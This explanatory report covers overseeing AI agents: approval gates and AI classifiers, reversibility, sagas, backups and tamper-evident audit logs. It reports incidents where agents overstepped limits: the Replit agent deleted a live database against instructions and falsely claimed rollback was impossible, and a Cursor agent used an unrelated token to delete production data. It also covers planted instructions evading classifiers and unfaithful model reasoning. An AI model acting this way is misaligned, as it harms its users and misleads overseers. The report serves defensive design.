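Tencent's engineers use CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code. A programmer's requests would be hard to sort into tiers in advance, so CodeBuddy sets permissions by type of action.

| Type of action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Read files and list folders | No approval |
| Edit files | Approval, which lasts for the current session |
| Run a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) | Approval, which lasts permanently for that project or command |
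| Make a network request | Approval |
| Use an outside tool through the Model Context Protocol | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check when a new tool server is first used |

Users and organisations can adjust the defaults for each project. They might allow routine edits without approval in a prototype that has no access to live systems, but they should use stricter settings for a project that holds passwords or can deploy software.

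In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to run a command lasts longer than permission to edit a file, even though a command can do far more damage. Tencent compensates by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a pattern for fetching documentation, and a later command fits the pattern but adds an unexpected step, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In IMDA's example, the explanation of a database backup states where the file will go and that the original data will not change. This helps users who cannot read the command, but they also cannot tell whether the explanation is right.

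### When a review is worth its cost

A company can decide whether an action should wait by comparing what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Review is worthwhile when

p × L × c > R + F

Here p is the probability that the action is harmful, L is the loss the company could not recover, and c is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions the reviewer stops. R is the cost of the review. F is the average cost per reviewed action of false alarms, in which the reviewer stops an acceptable action.

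The value of an approval gate depends on how often the reviewer catches bad actions. For example, if a payment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent and fraud would cause an unrecoverable loss of $20,000, the expected loss without review is $20. Assume that a review costs $3 and there are no false alarms. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of fraudulent payments, the rate at which people stopped a dangerous command in an experiment by Anthropic, saves an average of $2.72, which is 28 cents less than the review costs. A reviewer who catches 80% saves $16, a net gain of $13.

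The same formula gives the payment size above which review pays for itself. This threshold is $3,750 at a catch rate of 0.8 and about $22,000 at 0.136. A company with weak reviewers could raise its threshold, but it could also raise its catch rate. If phoning the supplier raised the rate from 0.136 to 0.8, it would save another $13.28 per payment, so the call would be worth making if it cost less than that.

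If a reviewer wrongly stops 2 per cent of good payments, and each false alarm costs $50 in delay and enquiries, the average cost of a review rises by about $1. This raises the lowest worthwhile catch rate from 15 to 20 per cent.

The least certain number is usually p, the chance of fraud. Companies seldom know it well, so they should try several values. If it were really 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $2, and a $3 review would not be worthwhile even if the reviewer caught every fraud. Companies should also depart from the formula where a single loss could ruin them, because the formula uses only averages. For a change of bank details, L should include every payment likely to go to the new account before someone notices.

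The catch rate may fall as requests increase. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes at first but becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. When that number was 25, 42 per cent of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer was sent 64 per cent of a coding agent's actions, and 57 per cent got through if the reviewer was sent all of them. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages can't be used to predict results in a real office. But if fatigue works at all like this, each unnecessary request makes the reviewer worse at judging the necessary ones, and R leaves out this effect.

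### Choosing the approver

For some requests, the right approver is the person who asked for the action, who is often also the easiest to reach. An employee can approve a new password because they know whether they asked for one. Dayos sends changes to the chart of accounts to an engineer, because the employee is less likely to know whether such a change will disrupt another system.

An approver needs the authority to take the action personally, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, and a way to check the facts independently of the agent. For the invoice agent, payments above £5,000 could go to the accounts manager, and those above the manager's own £20,000 limit to the finance director. A change of bank details needs a clerk with time to call the supplier. Seniority adds little to this check, because if the invoice is forged, a director who only reads the request is relying on the same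 forgery as the agent.

Even suitable approvers may disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had an AI model label 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "cautious" reviewer labelled 45 safe, and the "pragmatic" one 87. Human approvers may differ by more or less than this, but a company that wants consistent decisions should write down what approvers must check and when they must refuse.

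### Single actions, whole plans or exceptions

Approving each action separately gives the most precise control. A clerk approving a payment sees the exact account and amount, and the agent can't make the payment until the clerk agrees. The drawback is that people may have to answer many approval prompts. Wang and colleagues note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens.

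People seem to examine an agent's plans more closely than its requests for single actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. These figures suggest that users read plans before they answer. They do not show that users catch more dangers in plans, since someone may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

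A plan's weakness is that the agent writes it before it has found all the relevant information. A plan to "process last night's invoices" limits the agent very little. A list of 40 payments, each with a supplier, an account and an amount, is much better because the manager can approve it once and software can then block any payment that differs from it.

Checkpoints during the work are a compromise. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places them by weighing the time that checks take against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. A study of 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their errors compared these checkpoints with a single confirmation at the end. With checkpoints, people finished 13.54 per cent faster, and 81 per cent preferred them. The study measured time on tasks that people could redo. A fraudulent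 payment may be impossible to reverse, so its checkpoint has to come before the payment is sent.

Under approval by exception, the agent works until something triggers a request for approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical triggers. In a US government consultation, Microsoft argued for this approach, proposing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to people. Approval by exception makes the least work for approvers, but they never see a harmful action that looks ordinary. Low confidence is an especially unreliable trigger because an agent can be confident and wrong. A company that uses this approach should therefore also inspect some of the actions that triggered no request, as Dayos does in its first tier.

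The invoice agent could use all three methods. The manager would approve the morning's payment list as a plan, a clerk would approve each change of bank details, and emails would wait for approval only if they departed from a standard form.

### Automated approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some turned off the permission system to avoid them. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions.

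The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and the use of outside tools. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without this check, since a programmer can review and reverse such edits later.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because web pages and files may contain planted instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot trace where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since added some context, including the project's standing instructions and, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to code, whether any such changes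 exist.

Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| What Anthropic tested | Number | Error rate, quick check only | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
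| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday work but also the least certain, because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Independent tests by Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) and by Wu and colleagues found higher miss rates on tasks designed to be difficult.

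When dangerous actions are rare, even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can block more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Because of these false alarms, a refusal does not end the session. The agent receives an explanation and looks for a safer way to continue.

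Auto mode returns decisions to a person after the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, adds that an action does not run if the classifier returns no verdict. A user can override many refusals, but must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "You can delete files" would not authorise a particular deletion.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and it has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. It cited several tests, including the experiment in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. In another test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate across all the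 attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate reviewing agent decides whether it may take an action outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven, so three reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. In artificial tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3 per cent of actions that went too far.

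OpenAI's reviewer can read the results of tool calls, as the company's *Auto-review* explains, and can look up missing facts. This gives it more evidence than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it to any instructions planted in those results. It does not examine actions that the sandbox already allows, so its protection depends on how restrictive the sandbox is.

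## How actions are made reversible

Approval gates let some harmful actions through, whether a person or a classifier decides. The damage depends partly on whether the company can undo what the agent did. IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, and irreversibility is a common reason for requiring approval.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

An action is reversible if someone can restore a specified earlier state before a certain time, with acceptable effort and expense. The recovery window is the period in which this is possible. An action is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state but a later action can offset its effect, as a refund offsets a payment. An action is irreversible if neither is possible.

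*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses these three classes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for actions that change nothing and another for actions that are hard to recover from, for instance because recovery depends on an outside organisation.

An undo may restore some things and not others, so it is important to specify the state. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in a small database, and then deleted the table. The data was restored, but the database kept an empty internal table that it uses for numbering rows. An accounts clerk would consider the restoration complete, but an engineer comparing the database files from before and after might not.

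Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the undo must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A log that contains a supplier's old account number meets the first condition, but it cannot bring back a payment that only the bank can recall.

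The class of each of the invoice agent's actions therefore depends on the surrounding system and on what has happened since:

| Action | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Changes nothing outside the agent | The agent may have carried planted instructions or confidential figures into other actions |
| Match it to an order | Reversible: a clerk corrects the match | Once a payment relies on the match, correcting it does not correct the payment |
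| Change bank details | Reversible, if the database keeps the old number | The clerk can restore the number, but not money already sent to the new account |
| Schedule a payment | Reversible until the bank sends it | Compensable if the recipient or the bank returns the money, otherwise irreversible |
| Email the supplier | Reversible if the mail system holds messages for ten minutes | A second email can correct a wrong date, but the supplier still knows whatever the first one disclosed |

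Without the ten-minute hold, the email would be beyond recall at once, although the agent and the message would be exactly the same.

Waghmare and Sufi also drew up a draft register of 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. They provisionally rated 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change something. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's suggestions, only 75 of the new ratings matched the register, and most of the others were more severe. One reason was disagreement about whether to count the possibility of an outsider seeing a change. A company that classifies its own agent's actions will have to decide this too.

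### Delaying or rehearsing the effect

A dry run reports what an action would do without carrying it out. The payment tool could, for example, list the accounts and the total for a batch before sending anything. The preview can become outdated if a colleague edits a supplier's record before the real run. It also helps only if it changes nothing, and a command's wording doesn't reliably show whether the command will change anything. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may call a function that changes data.

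A staging copy is a duplicate of the live system, and an agent can make mistakes in the copy without affecting the original. This protection fails if the two are not fully separated, for example if they share a database or if the agent can find a password that works on both.

Delayed execution puts time between the agent's decision and its effect. The delay is useful only if a person or a program checks the action before the delay ends. Like any limit in software, it also has to cover every route to the action. A delay on outgoing email, for example, has to apply to emails that the agent sends through a script.

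### Keeping the earlier state

Version history stores the previous values of a record each time it changes. Soft deletion hides a record from users and erases it only after a set period. Both make small mistakes easy to correct, provided someone notices before the old copy expires. They restore the record but don't undo what happened in the meantime, so a supplier who was missing from the list for two days may still be paid late.

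A snapshot copies a whole file, database or machine at one moment. Its main weakness is that restoring it also removes whatever people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi demonstrated this with text files. An agent edited a file, a colleague then made a legitimate edit, and the researchers tried three ways of removing the agent's change.

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
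|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole snapshot | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Merge, using the saved copy for comparison | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's | Left the file alone |

If the accounts department restored last night's supplier database to correct one wrong account number, it would lose every correct change staff had made that day. Restoring only that field from its version history would be much safer.

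A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The software can cancel the whole group with a rollback command until the transaction commits, which makes the changes permanent. Agents' tools may commit sooner than their users expect. Waghmare and Sufi tested one database tool that committed each update before it returned a result to the agent, so a later rollback had nothing to cancel. They could still reverse the update because they had saved the old value. They restored it only if the record still held the agent's value, which protected later edits.

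A transaction covers only the systems that take part in it. The company's database can cancel its own changes, but not an instruction that the bank has already carried out.

### Sagas

In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a method for long processes that do not fit into one transaction. Their method, the saga, divides the process into steps that each commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the steps and C₁, C₂ and so on are the compensating actions, a saga that fails after its third step runs as follows:

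T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. A saga for paying Harrow Paper £3,200 could look like this:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve £3,200 of the day's £40,000 limit | Release the reservation |
| 2 | Mark the invoice as being paid | Mark it as open |
| 3 | Schedule the payment with the bank for 17:00 | Cancel the payment |
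| 4 | Enter the payment in the accounts | Enter an equal and opposite amount |
| 5 | Email Harrow Paper to confirm | Email a correction |

Suppose the accounting software rejects step 4 because somebody has closed the books for the month. The saga cancels the payment, reopens the invoice and releases the £3,200. Harrow Paper never learns of the problem, because the email is the last step and has not been sent. Putting the hardest action to undo last reduces the number of failures that involve it.

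Now suppose the bank had sent the money immediately, so the cancellation fails. If the saga continued, it would reopen an invoice that the company has already paid, and the agent might pay it again. The software should instead stop, keep the invoice blocked and call a person, who can either ask Harrow Paper to return the money or accept the payment and correct the accounts. Compensating actions can fail too, so they need their own error handling. Sah and colleagues include failure during compensation in their list of faults but did not test it.

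Sagas also expose intermediate states that a transaction would hide. A manager who looks at the invoice between steps 2 and 4 sees a payment in progress that the software may soon cancel.

### When the confirmation never arrives

A network fault may also stop the bank's confirmation from reaching the company after the bank has carried out step 3. The agent's software then can't determine whether the payment happened, and it may pay twice if it tries again.

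Sah and colleagues simulated this fault in 12 business tasks, including a bank transfer and a subscription renewal. In the main experiment, agents using two small open-weight models completed the tasks 84 per cent of the time when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 47 per cent of the cases they could otherwise complete. Software that just repeated the request caused a duplicate effect in 53 per cent of trials. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer commercial model, did worse, with duplicates in 66 per cent, so greater ability did not solve the problem.

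The standard remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each request. If a server receives the same label twice, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. Adding keys reduced duplicates only from 53 to 45 per cent, because just three of the 12 services checked them. When the researchers made all 12 services check the keys in a further experiment with the commercial models, there were no duplicates and the success rate rose from 33 to 97 per cent. A company should find out whether its bank checks these keys before giving an agent a payment tool.

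In four tasks where a fault interrupted a change with several parts, agents with keys never recovered. Software that first inspected the remote system recovered in 26 per cent of cases, but all of these recoveries were in one task, where it could both see what had happened and finish the change.

### Noticing in time

A recovery window is useful only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose that staff are equally likely to discover an undetected error in any hour. The detection delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of noticing in time is

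1 − e^(−W/m)

where W is the length of the recovery window, m is the mean detection delay, and e is about 2.718.

| Mean delay | Noticed within a 24-hour window | Noticed within a 48-hour window | Window needed to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 86% | 98% | 36 hours |
| 24 hours | 63% | 86% | 3 days |
| 48 hours | 39% | 63% | 6 days |

Only the ratio of W to m matters, so halving the delay has the same effect as doubling the window. A bank or software vendor often sets the window, but the company can reduce the delay itself by checking its accounts more often. The time needed to act also shortens the window. If reaching the right person at the bank takes four hours, a 24-hour window is effectively 20 hours, and the 86 and 39 per cent fall to 81 and 34.

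Faster detection can also change which actions need approval. In the earlier example of a $20,000 payment, a $3 review that caught 80 per cent of frauds saved an average of $16. Suppose the bank returns the full sum if the company reports a fraud within 24 hours. With a mean delay of 48 hours, the average unrecovered loss per fraud is about $12,100, so a review saves an average of $9.70, which is more than it costs. With a mean delay of 12 hours, the average loss is about $2,700, and a review saves only $2.17, which is less than it costs.

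Real delays are often less regular than the formula assumes. Suppose a daily check finds half of all misdirected payments within two hours, and the company discovers the other half after 30 days, when the supplier asks for its money. The mean delay is about 15 days. The formula would predict that the company catches 6 per cent of the errors within 24 hours, but it would catch half. Companies should therefore measure the share of errors they find before the window closes, rather than rely on the average delay.

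### What nobody can undo

If an agent emails one supplier's prices to another, deleting the message does not make the reader forget the prices. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure as irreversible even when a tool can delete the message, and they do not allow a company to reclassify it. Some disclosures are less serious because the company can make the information useless, for example by changing a leaked password, but it cannot do this with a salary or a medical record.

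People also act on what an agent tells them. A supplier who receives confirmation that £8,000 will arrive on Friday may order materials that afternoon. A correction on Monday doesn't cancel that order. If the agent accepted a quotation, the company may have a contract that deleting the email would not cancel. The company would probably have to negotiate a way out, which could cost far more than the original mistake.

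Undoing an action can cause harm if someone has since built on its result. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and another user then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but also destroyed the other user's row. A test that only compared the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery.

Some errors are irreversible as soon as they are made. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined 30 sequences of actions in which agents had made mistakes in *SecondChance*. In nine of them, they could identify the exact point at which repair became impossible, and it was always the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors were still repairable at the end of the sequence. Faster detection would not have helped with the nine, because only a control before the action could have prevented them.

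### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. The agent came from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying the service and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent did its development work on the same database that the live application used, rather than on a separate copy where a mistake would have been harmless.

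The agent falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had recovered the data "manually", but his own post is the better evidence. According to The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups and offered a one-click restore.

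According to SaaStr's account, the agent made the false statement partly because it lacked access to Replit's documentation about backups. Replit later gave it that access and separated development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current guide, *Data recovery*, customers on the Core plan get seven days of history for a live database, so they will need another backup if they notice a problem after that.

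A similar case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when a credential failed, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The volume contained both the live database and the backups that PocketOS relied on.

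PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the API, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway also kept backups at another site in case of disasters. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. Crane complained that Railway's tokens gave access to everything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the website did not make the choice obvious.

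The data was recoverable in both cases, but each customer had reason to believe it was not. SaaStr received false information from the agent, and PocketOS went more than a day without a clear answer from anyone. That delay is a strong reason to rehearse recovery before it is needed.

### Why the agent should not control its own backups

As the PocketOS deletion shows, a single mistake can remove both the data and the backup if one credential can delete both. An attacker who takes control of the invoice agent through a forged invoice can also delete whatever the agent can.

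An agent may also make things worse while trying to fix its own mistake. Dokme and colleagues found that some models left a mistake in place and kept changing the affected record. In one set of tasks, two of the weaker models did this in about a quarter of their runs, though three others never did. If such an agent could also overwrite the backups, it might destroy the last good copy.

The company should therefore keep backups under a separate account, so that the agent cannot use its credentials to alter or delete them. The agent can still ask for a restoration. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent request a rollback and give a reason, but not change anything directly. The invoice agent's request could go to a clerk, who would check what staff had changed since the backup.

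Software outside the agent should also confirm that a backup exists before a risky action begins. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an action as reversible only after receiving this confirmation. When the researchers made the backup unavailable, the system classed an edit as irreversible, and the edit did not go ahead.

### Undo systems built for agents

*GoEX* (2024) was an early proposal to let an agent act and have the user check the result afterwards. It combined an undo function with limits on the damage an action could cause. *NaSh* (2025) proposed that each service should return instructions for undoing an action, along with any deadline. If one request set off actions in several services, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole request. The invoice agent's overseers could then see how long they had to undo an action, but only if banks and software vendors supplied the information.

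Later systems borrow more directly from databases. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two of them. SagaLLM uses a language model to plan compensating actions when it constructs a workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken so that a separate "undo agent" can reverse them. SagaLLM's approach is flexible, but a model that misunderstands a payment may also plan the wrong way to compensate for it.

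An undo system also has to keep the agent's context consistent with the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always remove recent material from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. If the system rolled back the invoice agent's context to before a payment but didn't reverse the payment, the agent might pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use in the next one.

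The Cordon system (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays outside effects until it can examine the whole task. It makes local changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue, and tracks which information went into each. When the task is finished, it either releases everything or discards it. Examining the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as an agent that reads a log containing a password, summarises it, and puts the summary in a message to colleagues.

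In tests on 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, but this figure comes from only five test sequences and covers local changes, not messages already sent. Holding everything until the end is impractical for some work. For example, the invoice agent may have to email a supplier a question and wait for the reply before it can finish the task.

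Research systems that can undo an agent's effects on the outside world are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents' memory and state and found that 27 offered any kind of rollback. Some of these only correct an agent's stored information, so fewer than 27 could undo a payment or a deletion.

Agents are also poor at repairing their own mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents that operated a computer restored an earlier state without prompting in less than 1 per cent of cases on average. Dokme and colleagues placed 12 models in situations where an agent had just made a real error. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, finished the task without causing other damage and, if there was a user, told them about the error. The best model managed this in 16 per cent of cases without help, and in 27 per cent when given a repair plan.

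Those rates include errors that were impossible to fix or had no known fix. With a plan, the best model recovered in 54 per cent of cases where a fix was known. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, so the strongest commercial systems may do better. For most models, learning that an error had occurred, or even where it was, made almost no difference to recovery.

Completing the task can also hide an uncorrected mistake. In one set of tests, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the check for task completion had left the original mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. An accounts department that checked only whether the agent had paid every invoice would miss a duplicate payment. To find it, someone would have to compare the bank statement with the orders.

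## What an audit trail records and how it is protected

Comparing the bank statement with the orders can reveal a duplicate payment, but not why the agent paid twice or who allowed it. To find that out, an investigator needs an audit trail, a record that lets others establish what happened, which agent did it, and on whose authority. IMDA counts logging among an agent's core components and says it serves monitoring, debugging and accountability. Accountability is the most demanding of these uses, because the reader may be an outsider who sees the record a year later and has no reason to take the company's word.

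### From questions to a log entry

Suppose somebody queries the £3,200 that the invoice agent paid to Harrow Paper. The investigator's questions determine what the log should contain.

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The action, its exact inputs, and the state before and after |
| Which agent did it? | The agent's identity, the run, and the versions of the model, instructions and tool |
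| On whose authority? | The principal, the token and the policy in force |
| With what information? | The documents and records that the agent had read, in the versions it read |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the time and what they saw, or the rule that made approval unnecessary |
| What followed? | The result, and links to later actions and corrections |

A complete entry for the payment might look like this:

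| Field | Content | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 48,213; 3 November 2026, 10:15:04 | Log service |
| Action | Schedule £3,200 to Harrow Paper, account on file ending 4471, for 17:00 | Payment server |
| Before and after | Day's total: £11,000, then £14,200. Invoice HP-2207: open, then being paid | Payment server |
| Agent | Invoice agent, run 0311-02, step 37 | Payment server, from the token |
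| Versions | Exact model version; instructions 14; payment tool 3.2 | Agent's application |
| Authority | Accounts manager; token 9f2c; daily policy 6 | Authorisation server |
| Information | Invoice HP-2207, order 5512 and version 12 of the supplier's record | Agent's application |
| Approval | None needed: below £5,000 and to an account on file | Payment server |
| Stated reason | "Invoice matches order 5512" | Model |
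| Result | Accepted at 10:15:06, bank reference B-771902 | Bank |

The approval field contains a reason because a blank could mean either that nobody had to approve the payment or that the record of the approval had gone missing. If a clerk had approved the payment, the entry should also record what the clerk's screen displayed, so that an auditor can judge whether the clerk had good grounds.

The company should log each payment request before sending it to the bank, then add the result. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the log will still show an unfinished payment that somebody can investigate. The company should also log refusals, since the blocked £1,900 payment to Harrow Paper's supposed new account may be the first sign of a forgery.

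Booth and colleagues also want systems to track where an agent's prompts and data came from. If the clerk later discovers that an invoice was forged, the company can use this information to find every other action that relied on the invoice.

### How traces connect the entries

A list of entries in order of time becomes hard to follow when several agents work at once. A trace solves this by nesting the records. Suppose the invoice agent consults a second agent, which has its own permission to look up orders. The trace of one payment might be:

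- Run 0311-02: pay last night's invoices
  - Tool call: read invoice HP-2207
  - Request to the order agent: find the matching order
    - Tool call: search orders
    - Tool call: open order 5512
  - Tool call: schedule payment

Engineers call each line a span. A span contains its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, and that of the span directly above it, so software can rebuild the nesting even if the records arrive late and from different machines. The invoice agent must pass the trace identifier to the order agent when it contacts it, or the order agent's work will look like an unrelated run. The bank doesn't take part in the company's tracing, so an investigator has to use the payment reference to connect the bank's records to the trace.

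OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for logs and other monitoring data, has conventions for AI agents. They give standard names to operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool, and to details such as the agent's identifier and the model. At the start of 2026, the project still labelled these conventions as in development, and it had already renamed the field for the model's provider. A company that adopts them should record which version it used, because a search written for this year's field names may miss last year's logs.

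The conventions are meant for engineers looking for faults, and auditors need more detail. By default, the conventions leave out prompts and the inputs and results of tool calls, which can be large and sensitive. A default trace could therefore show that the agent called the payment tool but not the amount or the account. Companies also commonly keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find out why a tool is slow, but it doesn't help an auditor examine a disputed payment that isn't in it.

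### The agent's account and other systems' records

The "Recorded by" column in the example matters because the sources differ in reliability. The model wrote the stated reason. The agent's application recorded the documents and versions, so a fault in that application could make those fields wrong. The payment server and the bank recorded what they received and did, without relying on the agent's description.

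An investigator should start with the bank's and the server's records and treat the model's text as a claim to test, because it can be as wrong as the Replit agent's statement about the rollback. If the invoice agent reports that it confirmed a new account number with the supplier by email, the investigator can check the mail system for that email. A mismatch is useful evidence because it shows where the agent's report was wrong.

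Like backups, these records should be outside the agent's control. The simplest arrangement is a log service that accepts new entries from the agent's application but gives it no command for changing old ones.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can offer good leads, but it may not show what drove the action. A model produces it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it mentions every influence on the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but the experiment shows why a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a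 cause. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may introduce further errors.

Changing the input is a better test. If the investigator suspects that a sentence in an invoice led the agent to change bank details, they can run the same agent many times with the sentence and many times without it. A large difference in how often the agent makes the change would be strong evidence that the sentence mattered. This works only if the log contains the exact inputs and versions and the provider still offers that version of the model.

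### Detecting changes to the log

A dishonest employee who redirected a payment would have a reason to edit the log afterwards. Tamper-evident logs allow others to detect such edits, though they do not prevent them. Most rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

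A hash chain links each entry to everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with entry i, and h(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous entry. Suppose the employee changes entry 2 from £3,200 to £2,300. A checker who recalculates h(2) gets a different value from the stored one. If the employee replaces the stored h(2) as well, h(3) no longer matches, because its calculation used the old h(2). The same check detects when somebody inserts an entry, moves one or removes one from the middle.

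The chain alone misses two kinds of tampering. If the employee deletes the last ten entries, the rest still form a valid chain. The employee can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, since the hash function is public and an ordinary computer can calculate a million hashes in seconds.

To detect either change, someone outside the employee's control must hold a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. The company could send both to its auditor every hour. If anyone later rewrote or deleted entries made before the last copy, the log would no longer match it. An insider could still alter newer entries unnoticed, so the interval between copies determines how much of the log is exposed.

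The person who controls a hash-chained log can rewrite all of it without detection unless someone independent holds a hash. That outsider doesn't have to run the log or see its contents. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a European Commission website, therefore overstates what hash chains can do by recommending them as a simple way to get tamper evidence "without a trusted third party".

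A hash also can't prove who wrote an entry. If a clerk might later deny having approved a payment, the clerk should sign the approval digitally with a key only they control. Security engineers call this non-repudiation.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to work through all the entries that follow. With a million entries, this is slow and may expose a lot of unrelated information.

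In a Merkle tree, the log service hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single value, called the root, remains. To prove that the log contains the Harrow Paper payment, the company gives the auditor the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor uses these to recalculate the root and compares the result with a root they already hold.

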